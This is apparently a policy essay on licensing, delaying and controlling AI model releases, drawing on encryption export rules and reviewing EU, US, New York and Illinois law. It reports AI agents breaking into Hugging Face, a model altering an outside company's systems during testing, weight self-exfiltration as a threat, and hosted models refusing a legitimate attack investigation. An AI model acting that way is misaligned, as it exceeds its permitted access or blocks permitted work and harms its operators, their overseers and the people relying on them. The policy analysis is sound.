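From 14 January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption products of any strength to individuals and businesses everywhere except in countries under embargo. Anyone who published free source code only had to tell the government where it was, and could do so by email. The government had commercial as well as legal reasons for the change. The Bureau promised to protect American exporters from any disadvantage if the European Union freed its own trade in encryption, and *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) records that the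 EU abolished its internal controls that year. In October, a second Bureau rule, also called *Revisions to Encryption Items*, further relaxed controls on exports to EU members and eight other countries.

The government could no longer keep strong encryption from foreigners in general, but it could still partly deny it to particular countries. The January rule kept the embargoes on states such as Iran and North Korea, and still required licences for many sales to other governments. But under the same rule, posting source code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a prohibited buyer. People in Iran could therefore download the code, even though the embargo could still stop an American company from selling them a product.

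Officials had lost most of their power to refuse foreign sales, but they could still learn what companies were selling. Companies had to submit many products for technical review before selling them abroad, and report some exports afterwards. The Bureau explained that the review was meant to classify products, not to delay or deny sales.

Intelligence agencies that wanted to read foreign messages needed other methods. Encryption protects a message between sender and recipient, so an agency can try to read it on a device at either end or get it from a company that stores a readable copy. How much intelligence they recovered this way is largely secret.

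*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats the attempt to control encryption as a warning for AI policy, because both technologies run on general-purpose hardware, have no physical form and have many legitimate uses. Gomes argues that open weights resemble encryption more than they resemble the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The comparison supports the verdicts on denying access to a published model and recalling it, since a government that could not contain four pages of encryption code should not expect to contain a popular model once people have downloaded it.

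The comparison with encryption is much less useful for the next model. Under the January rule, companies could lengthen the keys in an approved product without another review if they certified that nothing else had changed. A longer key strengthens encryption at almost no cost, whereas a stronger AI model usually requires another expensive training run on thousands of chips. Encryption regulators never had a comparable step to control, so their failure is weak evidence against licensing large training runs.

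Losing control of an AI model may also cause very different harm from losing control of encryption. Strong encryption protects payments and private messages, and the government gave privacy and electronic commerce as reasons for relaxing the rules. Encryption can help criminals hide what they are doing, but it doesn't teach them to do things they couldn't do before, the way a model that guided a beginner through making a pathogen would.

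Bernstein's case also does not settle whether American law protects the publication of model weights. Fletcher relied on programmers reading source code to understand one another's ideas, and left open whether object code, the version a computer runs, deserves the same protection. Weights seem closer to object code, since even their developers cannot read them like a program. Her withdrawn opinion does not bind other courts, but a developer who was refused permission to publish would probably make the same arguments. She also noted that a government may be able to block publication if it proves that this would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The government never claimed that about Snuffle, but it might be able to prove it about a model that made a deadly pathogen easy to produce.

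## What a rule that only delays is worth

Suppose a licensing rule blocks the public release of a model that is good at hacking, but six months later a company in another country publishes an equally good one. The rule didn't stop the capability from spreading, but if software companies spent those months fixing the flaws such a model can find, attackers will gain much less from it than they would have six months earlier. The rule's value depends on how long it delayed the spread and on what defenders did in the meantime.

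### Why there is time to prepare

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains where this time comes from. Chips and training methods both improve, so the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls quickly. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over time, more people can therefore afford any given capability, which the paper calls the access effect. The same improvements let a company train a better model each year without spending more, which the paper calls the performance effect.

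Suppose one company spends $1 billion on training, a smaller one spends $10 million and a hobbyist spends $10,000. The largest company will usually reach a dangerous capability first and the hobbyist last. By the time the hobbyist reaches it, the largest company should have a considerably better model. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. Governments can use this time to prepare for a threat they have already seen, and the leading developers can help them with stronger models than the attackers will have.

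The critical period can be shorter than it looks, because a developer may not notice what its model can do until the public is already using it. Publishing the model's weights ends the period immediately. Some dangerous tools may also come from smaller developers. AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computation used for OpenAI's GPT-3, so a small laboratory could be the first to build a similar tool that helps with biological weapons.

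A better model also does not guarantee a good defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still cannot find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

### What defenders can do with the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" for anything that reduces the harm from a capability without changing who has it, and divides it into avoidance, defence and remedy. If the threat is an AI-assisted attack on a power company, avoidance means making the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through agreements to prosecute attackers across borders. Defence means stopping an attempt from succeeding, perhaps by finding and repairing flaws in the company's software. Remedy means limiting the damage afterwards, for instance with backup generators for hospitals and practice in restarting the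 grid.

Remedies are particularly useful when nobody knows what form an attack will take. A generator keeps a hospital running whatever caused the power cut, whereas a software patch closes one flaw.

Bernardi and colleagues do not assume that people will use the time well. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The people who have to act may not know about the threat or may lack money or technical staff, and some measures need several countries to cooperate. A delay alone does not solve any of these problems. Six extra months will be worth much more to a water company that already has a budget and a list of repairs than to one that has neither.

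### The dispute over nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that preparing for the spread of dangerous models is not enough, and that governments must prevent it. They proposed keeping models that could be used for catastrophic attacks away from terrorists and other malicious people indefinitely. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure model weights against theft, and technical safeguards would stop models from helping with attacks.

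The case for this strategy is that enough people are willing to commit mass murder that somebody will try to use AI for it. Existing defences cannot reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts all of this but denies that a strict, indefinite ban on access is the answer.

Toner's main argument is that misuse depends on a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox, and that the cost of reproducing any fixed level keeps falling. She compares this with a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

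An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that even nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously expensive. It has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because weapons depend on a scarce physical material. The chips used to train AI offer a similar point of control because, as Barnett notes, a few factories produce virtually all of the most advanced ones. But controlling chips helps only while a dangerous model takes thousands of them to train, and it does little to stop someone from running a finished model on eight.

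Toner would instead treat the gap between leading models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", similar to the critical period that Pilz and colleagues describe. She suggests two ways to lengthen it. One is to delay the spread of a capability, and she supports keeping new models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. A forecast made three months sooner gives defenders as much extra time as a three-month delay, without restricting anyone's access to a model.

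The two sides disagree most about harms for which no defence will be ready in time. If a capability takes one year to spread, but developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment takes five, adaptation leaves people exposed for four years. Toner admits that her strategy could fail in this way, or because AI advances so quickly that several threats arrive together. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the spread of a capability that strongly favours attackers or would be too invasive to defend against. Protecting people from AI-driven manipulation, for example, might require monitoring their private messages.

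This is a good argument for trying harder to restrict models that could help make pathogens, but it does not show that the restrictions would last. If the cost of training such a model falls a hundredfold during those five years, a government may end up with both an intrusive system of control and a widely available capability. It would need to work on the vaccines from the first day whether or not the restrictions lasted.

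The two sides disagree less about the next year or two than it seems. Toner reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she questions them, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt, which is close to what she wants. A regulator could therefore impose a short delay without settling the dispute, but would have to address it if the defences were still not ready when the delay was due to end. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escaped human control.

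### EternalBlue and WannaCry

Computer security has an earlier example of a delay with well-known dates. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in the Windows file-sharing system. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool that exploited the flaw and is widely believed to have come from the US National Security Agency. On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, then encrypted their files and demanded a ransom.

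Defenders had a month's lead before the leak and another four weeks before the attack. Any organisation that installed the patch in that time closed the route WannaCry used to spread. Many did not, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, so the lead did not help them. Windows XP users had little chance to use it, because Microsoft no longer supported XP and offered a free patch to all of them only after the attack had begun.

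Nobody could take EternalBlue back, and a second destructive program, NotPetya, used it in June. An organisation that had been lucky in May still had to install the patch. The delay most helped organisations with up-to-date systems and staff to maintain them, which were probably also best able to cope with an attack.

Microsoft's customers had a patch for a known flaw, but a new AI model that finds unknown flaws is harder to prepare for because defenders don't yet know what to repair. If they get the model before attackers do, they can use it to find those flaws.

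### What defenders fixed with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in April 2026 gave some defenders that chance. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the project's initial participants, of which there were about 50. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join.

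The model found flaws quickly. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000, 400 of them serious.

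Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and found 6,202 serious flaws by the model's estimate. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75.

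Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Developers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Others were overwhelmed, and a few had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

The first reason became less convincing as the months passed. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's records on 8 September, when the 90 days had expired for everything reported by 22 May. Only 2,736 of the 26,153 findings had reached the company's public ledger, which suggests that many were still waiting to be checked or reported. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the totals at 37,966 findings and 217 recorded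 fixes, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) wrongly presented the 217 fixes as the result of the whole project. Mozilla alone had fixed more than that by May. The figure apparently leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products, and it may also miss unannounced fixes. Not all the findings were useful. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, says the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

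Even with those corrections, the time helped some defenders far more than others. A company that owns its code and employs security staff can find and repair a flaw itself. Anthropic reports that business customers using a weaker, publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. A volunteer maintainer has to read a stranger's report, decide whether it is right and write a patch in their spare time. If a government delays a model's release to protect software that everyone depends on, paying maintainers may do more good than another month of delay.

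Writing a patch is not enough either. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance told TechTarget that a published patch gives attackers a complete blueprint for attacking anyone who has not installed it. As the Firefox test with GLM-5.3 showed, an open-weight model can now follow such a blueprint cheaply. So finding more flaws during a delay could make organisations that are slow to install patches less safe, unless suppliers also make updates quicker and easier to install.

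### When defenders need an open model

Delaying the release of open weights can also take a tool away from defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions to examine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff first sent them to leading closed models through their APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the files were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

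Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data, including the passwords and keys in it, never left the company.

Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company's business is distributing open models, so it has an interest in showing they are useful, but its account of the refusals is specific and Anthropic could easily have disputed it.

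Providers can reduce the problem by approving investigators in advance. Anthropic already has a programme that lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. Advance approval would deal with the refusals, but investigators would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

The case also shows that some defenders lose little from a delay. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking but good enough to analyse the attack. Hugging Face would still have had it under a rule that held back only the next, more capable open model. But if the rule had held back GLM-5.2 itself until August, Hugging Face would have lacked the best open-weight model for the job during the attack.

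### The value of keeping a choice open

Delay can be worthwhile even if defenders do nothing with the extra time, because the regulator may learn whether the model is dangerous before making a choice it cannot reverse. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping such a choice open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974, in an analysis of whether to develop a natural area, and Claude Henry reached a similar result independently the same year. If someone expects to learn more soon, an irreversible step needs a higher expected benefit than a reversible one to be worth taking now. Barnett's advice that governments should act early rests on the same reasoning.

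For example, suppose a model brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. It has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous, in which case it also causes harm worth 80 in each period that people can use it. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the model is dangerous, even if the developer has not released it.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 2 | 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 2 | 4 |
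| Wait, then release only if safe | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Release now, recall if dangerous | 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 2 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 11 |

Waiting is worth more than twice as much as releasing the model irrevocably, even though the expected benefits of release exceed the expected harm. Waiting gives up 2 in the first period and gains 7 in the second, because the developer avoids a one-in-ten chance of a net loss of 70. Release with recall is better still, since users get the benefits immediately and the developer can withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. This is a reason to prefer a hosted service to open weights while the danger is uncertain.

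The advantage of recall over waiting depends partly on the size of the harm. If the harm were 120 instead of 80, the first period would have an expected value of −2, so release with recall would be worth 7, while waiting would still be worth 9. A regulator who fears very serious harm should therefore not allow an early release merely because the developer can end it later.

Waiting is also worth less if a rival is about to release an equal model. Let q be the probability that a rival releases its own version in the second period, given that the model is dangerous. The expected loss from this is 0.1 × q × 70, or 7q, so waiting is worth 9 − 7q. If q exceeds 5/7, or about 71%, waiting is worth less than releasing immediately, which is worth 4.

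The length of the delay affects q. If open-weight models tend to match a capability after four to seven months, a rival is less likely to catch up during a six-week review than during a year-long ban. Regulators should also be wary when a developer claims that a rival will release such a model anyway, because two developers who both act on that claim make it true. A regulator with authority over both can reduce q by making them both wait, but it cannot do this with a rival abroad.

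Preparation can make waiting worthwhile even when the rival is certain to release (q = 1). Without preparation, waiting is then worth only 2. If defenders use the first period to reduce the possible harm from 80 to 50, the rival's release of a dangerous model would bring a net loss of 40 instead of 70. Waiting would then be worth 9 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, which is better than 4.

The comparison is fair only if defenders would have done nothing after an immediate release. If they would have made the same improvements by the second period anyway, immediate release would be worth 2 + (10 − 0.1 × 50) = 7 and would still be the better choice. With these numbers, delay is better only if defenders reduce the harm by over 20 more with it than they would without it. Early access to the model can help them do that, while a ban that also keeps the model from defenders makes it much harder.

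### When only release reveals the danger

The calculation assumes that the developer can learn whether the model is dangerous without releasing it, for example through testing. But some dangers may appear only when large numbers of people use a model in ways nobody thought to test. The developer then learns nothing by waiting. At the start of the second period, the chance that the model is dangerous is still one in ten, and releasing it has an expected value of 2, compared with 4 for immediate release. The developer who waits has lost a period of benefits.

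Release with recall is still worth 11, because the developer can learn from real use and act on it. OpenAI did this when it withdrew the faulty GPT-4o update. For dangers of this kind, requiring a hosted release before an open one is usually better than requiring the developer to keep the model entirely private.

The first release can be small. Suppose that in the first period the developer lets a tenth of the expected users try the model on the developer's own servers, with a tenth of the benefits and harm. It then publishes the weights in the second period unless the trial reveals a danger. If the trial would always reveal a danger that exists, this plan is worth 0.2 + 9 = 9.2. If it would reveal only half of all dangers, the plan is worth 5.7. The plan is better than immediate, irrevocable release as long as the trial has more than about a 26% chance of revealing a danger that exists.

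A trial with carefully chosen users may not reach even that figure for some dangers. An approved bank will not try to make a pathogen, and people using a model on the developer's servers cannot remove safeguards from the weights. Before relying on an uneventful trial, a regulator should ask which dangers the trial could have revealed and have specialists test for the rest. Those tests should include the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b.

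## Checking a law against these events and redrafting it

A single statute can contain one duty that ends when a developer releases a model and another that continues for years. Anyone checking whether a law would still work after a release, a theft or the arrival of equal models therefore has to go through it clause by clause:

1. Write down who has to act, at what moment, and what the duty acts on, such as the weights, a hosted service or a set of records.
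2. Imagine each event in turn. Ask whether the person who has to act is still within the government's reach, whether the moment can still arrive, and whether that person still controls the thing the duty acts on.
3. Suppose that everyone the clause binds complies perfectly from today, and write down what would change for the affected model.
4. Repeat the third step for the developer's next model.

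For example, a duty to test a model before release is still useful after a secret theft of the weights, but it serves no purpose once the weights are public. Records of how the developer trained the model remain just as useful after either event.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, usually the company that developed the model. Under Article 53, a provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give information about it to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Article 55 also requires the provider to test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

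These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and depend on the provider placing the model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that placing a model on the market means first supplying it as part of a commercial activity, whether for payment or for free. A company that posts weights for free as part of its business has therefore placed the model on the market. But if a thief takes a model that its developer has never supplied to anyone in the EU, the duties may never begin.

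Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market, if the provider builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk. But a company that is only testing a prototype has not obviously put anything into service, and the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident was a prototype of this kind.

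Article 53 excuses providers of open-source models from the duties to document the model and inform other companies. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. Mistral Large 4 might not qualify, because Mistral restricts who may offer it as a service. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that their providers must meet the additional duties even if the models are open-source. These terms still work well after a release, because a provider can document and explain a model it no longer controls.

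The Commission's strongest power is less effective against open-weight releases. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and the Act backs these requests with fines. A provider can withdraw an open-weight model by closing its download page, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. Article 93 also covers only providers, so it gives the Commission no power over a hosting site or a person running a copy. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, the power applies from 2 August 2026, which is six days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.

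The other measures in Article 93 are more useful after a release. The European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, for example by publishing a repaired version, and can make the provider's own commitments binding. Article 91 also lets the Commission request documents and information, which a provider still has after losing control of the weights.

People who alter a released model mostly fall outside these powers. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁴ FLOP. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

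### Thirty days for the US government

The US executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on developers to take part voluntarily. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. A developer that offered only one day would still be within the order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14.

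This part of the order no longer matters for any model whose weights are already public. After a secret theft, the government would have even more reason to test the model, but it would still need the developer's voluntary cooperation, because the order rules out using the framework as a basis for mandatory licensing. After any of the events, the clearinghouse set up by the order can still coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and prosecutors can still follow its instruction to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

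MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excludes open-weight models. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt it from the tests its predecessor would face. The exclusion lets a developer avoid review by publishing a model's weights, even though this is the only form of release it can't take back.

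Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a mandatory alternative, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training and safety tests, before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations to deploy the model.

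Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking, so a 60-day review would usually end before the capability had spread. The bill's weakness is that it lets the developer deploy if the government misses its deadline. This does limited damage if the model is hosted, because a later finding can still lead to a shutdown. But if the NSA were late reviewing an open-weight model, the developer could release the weights, and that release could not be undone.

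The bill is not law. The House has referred it to two committees. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law in December 2025. She signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed it on 6 July. Some of its main duties, the safety frameworks and outside audits required of large developers, do not start until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois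 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. New York uses the same revenue figure, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the state's original test combined 10²⁶ operations with training costs above $100 million, and that the state later adopted California's definition of a covered model.

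Several of the Illinois duties apply before release. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it secures unreleased weights, decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and manages the risks of that use. It must also send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months. These duties would have covered the period before the Hugging Face incident if the models involved were above the threshold.

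A developer must publish a report on a model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it deploys the model. Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the definition includes making a model available for copying. But the definition excludes access that is mainly for researching or evaluating the model. A company that shared a frontier model with approved researchers, as Meta did with LLaMA, could therefore arguably hand out thousands of copies without deploying it.

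The clause on stolen weights has a more serious gap. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but in Illinois unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Pozza and colleagues describe the same condition in the New York law. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it quietly for two years, the developer might never have to tell either state.

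An earlier version of the New York bill defined reportable incidents more broadly. Evidence of an increased risk of critical harm was enough, according to Willkie (2025). That version also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amending bill lowered these to $1 million and $3 million, according to BillTrack50. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum to count as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

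| Clause | Who acts, and when | Public release | Secret theft or self-exfiltration | Equal models elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: document the model | Provider, from placing it on the market | Works | Works if the model is on the market | Works for each provider within reach |
| EU: withdraw or recall | Provider, when the Commission requests it | Moot for downloaded copies | Works only on the provider's own service | Needs a request to each provider |
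| US order: early access | Volunteers, before release to trusted partners | Moot for that model | Works if the developer agrees | Works only for volunteers |
| American AI Security Act: NSA review | Developer, before release | Moot for that model | Still keeps the model from the public | Hard to enforce abroad |
| Illinois: secure unreleased weights | Large developer, before release | Ends for that model | Too late for the lost copy, but protects other models | Works for each large developer |
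| Illinois and New York: report stolen weights | Developer, after learning of an injury | Nothing to report | Fails unless somebody is hurt | Nothing to report |

### Bills written after the event

On 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a bill written in response. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models running on the servers of any company within US jurisdiction, including the OpenAI agents that carried out the attack. But nobody would have known to issue the order in time, because OpenAI took days to trace the attack to its own models. A shutdown power should therefore come with a duty to monitor models and report incidents. Even then, it would not reach copies of Kimi K3 on private machines.

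One objection is that officials could use such a power too readily. Anthropic, for example, disputed that the flaw behind the June order was serious. A Senate draft that would let the government block the release of unsafe models partly addresses this. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, writes that companies could challenge a decision in federal court. A court can hear the case before a release without much danger, but if a model is attacking other companies, the shutdown has to come first and the hearing soon after.

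Other proposals respond to the spread of Chinese open-weight models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar these models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that depends on them, according to MeriTalk. Yeni Şafak reports that in November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed also excluding Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

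A purchasing ban can be enforced without recovering any copies of a model, because it restricts the buyer. It could protect government systems from hidden faults in the model, but it would not stop anyone from using the same model to attack those systems. The committees examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere used Chinese models, but their report did not establish that this use had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information, so the case for a ban rests on the risk of harm.

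Anysphere also shows how hard it is to define a Chinese model. It is an American company, but it built its flagship coding model on one from Moonshot. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product, which would let an agency see where a model came from. The list would work only if suppliers knew what they had used and reported it honestly.

Critics argue that wider bans would stop the wrong people. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who expects that a US ban would affect legitimate American companies and researchers while attackers abroad downloaded the models anyway. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general is "a terrible idea", but would ban those that fail a safety assessment. He points out that a US ban could reach the hosting sites and cloud companies that most people rely on. He is right about most users, but he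 underestimates how easily determined ones can download a model by torrent and run it on their own chips.

Peng's objection is weaker against a ban on government purchases, because such a ban is not meant to keep models from attackers. A more relevant concern is that defenders sometimes need these models, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack. A federal agency in the same position would need an exception for security investigations on isolated computers.

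### When duties should begin

Moving a duty from release to training or internal use means it covers a dangerous model that a company has built but not yet released. Illinois does this with its quarterly summaries. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for companies whose AI systems help build new models.

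One drawback of early duties is that they have to rely partly on forecasts, because a developer can't fully test a model it hasn't trained. Reviewing every version would also slow harmless work, since researchers try many that nobody will ever use widely. A sensible trigger is the first time employees outside the research team can use the model, or the first time it runs as an agent with internet access. Both are easier to identify than Illinois's "extensive" internal use.

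Requiring developers to secure model weights is worthwhile for almost any frontier model, because security is the main measure that can prevent theft. Illinois requires large developers to describe their security practices and follow them, but sets no minimum, so an auditor could approve a company whose stated practices were weak as long as it followed them. The law could set a minimum on RAND's scale of security levels.

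Any fixed minimum will go out of date as attackers improve, so legislators could leave the details to an agency. ExecutiveGov describes a bill under which companies would get guidance, based on expert interviews and facility visits, to help them protect advanced models from intrusions. Guidance is easier to update than a statute, but a company can ignore it unless another law makes it binding.

The revenue test is another weakness, because a start-up with wealthy investors could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations before it earned $500 million a year. Illinois would require it to report incidents to the state but not to have a security framework, even though its weights would be as attractive to thieves as those of a higher-earning company. Small companies need protection from heavy paperwork, but one that can afford such a training run can probably afford to secure the model.

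### Conditions for publishing weights

A licensing law should treat opening an API and publishing weights as separate decisions, even for the same model. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers that let a developer release a model more openly as it demonstrates more safety. They note that one company can currently publish, with minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Holding both companies to the same conditions would remove the less careful one's advantage, at least within one jurisdiction.

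The American AI Security Act could apply this idea to its deadline. If the NSA had not finished after 60 days, the developer could open a hosted service but would still have to wait before publishing the weights. The NSA could then block publication forever by doing nothing, as officials could under the old encryption rules. To prevent this, the law could require the NSA to ask a court for each further extension and show what danger it was still investigating.

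Legislators can also offer companies incentives. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes to shield laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. This would give American businesses an alternative to Chinese models, which a ban alone would not do. A promised date could put pressure on the evaluators, so the agreement should state in advance that a failed evaluation cancels the release without penalty.

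### Hosts, thresholds and emergency powers

After a release, the companies that distribute and run a model are often the only ones a regulator can usefully order to act. A 2024 bill published by the US Congress would already have covered certain chips and rented computing infrastructure as well as frontier models. A law could require hosting sites and cloud companies to stop offering a model within a day of an official notice, and require firms that build products on it to install security fixes.

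These duties reach a few large companies quickly, but they also bring risks. A public list of prohibited models would show attackers what to look for, so regulators should send hosts the files' digital fingerprints confidentially. A host should be liable for ignoring a notice, but not for failing to recognise every altered copy. Otherwise, small sites may refuse all open models to be safe.

Thresholds need a review date. In Illinois, the state agency must recommend any changes to the law in an annual report, but the first report is not due until 1 January 2029. By then, more efficient training may have produced models that fall below the threshold but have the capabilities the law was meant to cover. The legislature would still have to act on the agency's recommendation.

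Article 53 provides a quicker method by letting the Commission itself amend the annexes that list what providers must document. Illinois could let its agency lower the computation threshold within limits set by the legislature, perhaps once a year after public consultation. Companies would then be less certain which of their models the law covered. The executive order uses measured ability instead of computation, so it would not miss an efficiently trained model. But its test covers only hacking, and the threshold is classified, so a developer cannot work out in advance whether a model will cross it.

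Emergency powers also take preparation. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. An order to the developer alone would fail as soon as anyone else had a copy, so the power should extend to hosts and cloud companies. Officials need a current list of contacts at each, and should practise using it. The orders should expire after a few days unless a court renews them, and allow exceptions for defenders. Critics may reasonably fear that a government would use even these limited powers against companies it disliked, so the law should name the evidence that officials must produce.

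### One clause, redrafted twice

The Illinois clause on stolen weights is a good one to redraft because the legislature could repair much of it by removing a condition. A first attempt might read:

> A frontier developer shall notify the Agency within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that a person or an AI system has taken or copied the weights of a frontier model without permission, or has gained access that would allow this, whether or not any harm has followed.

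If a foreign state steals a model, the developer now has to report it while investigators may still be able to trace the copy. The clause also covers self-exfiltration, because it mentions AI systems. Developers don't have to give notice of a planned release. They don't have to report distillation either, because nobody takes any weights.

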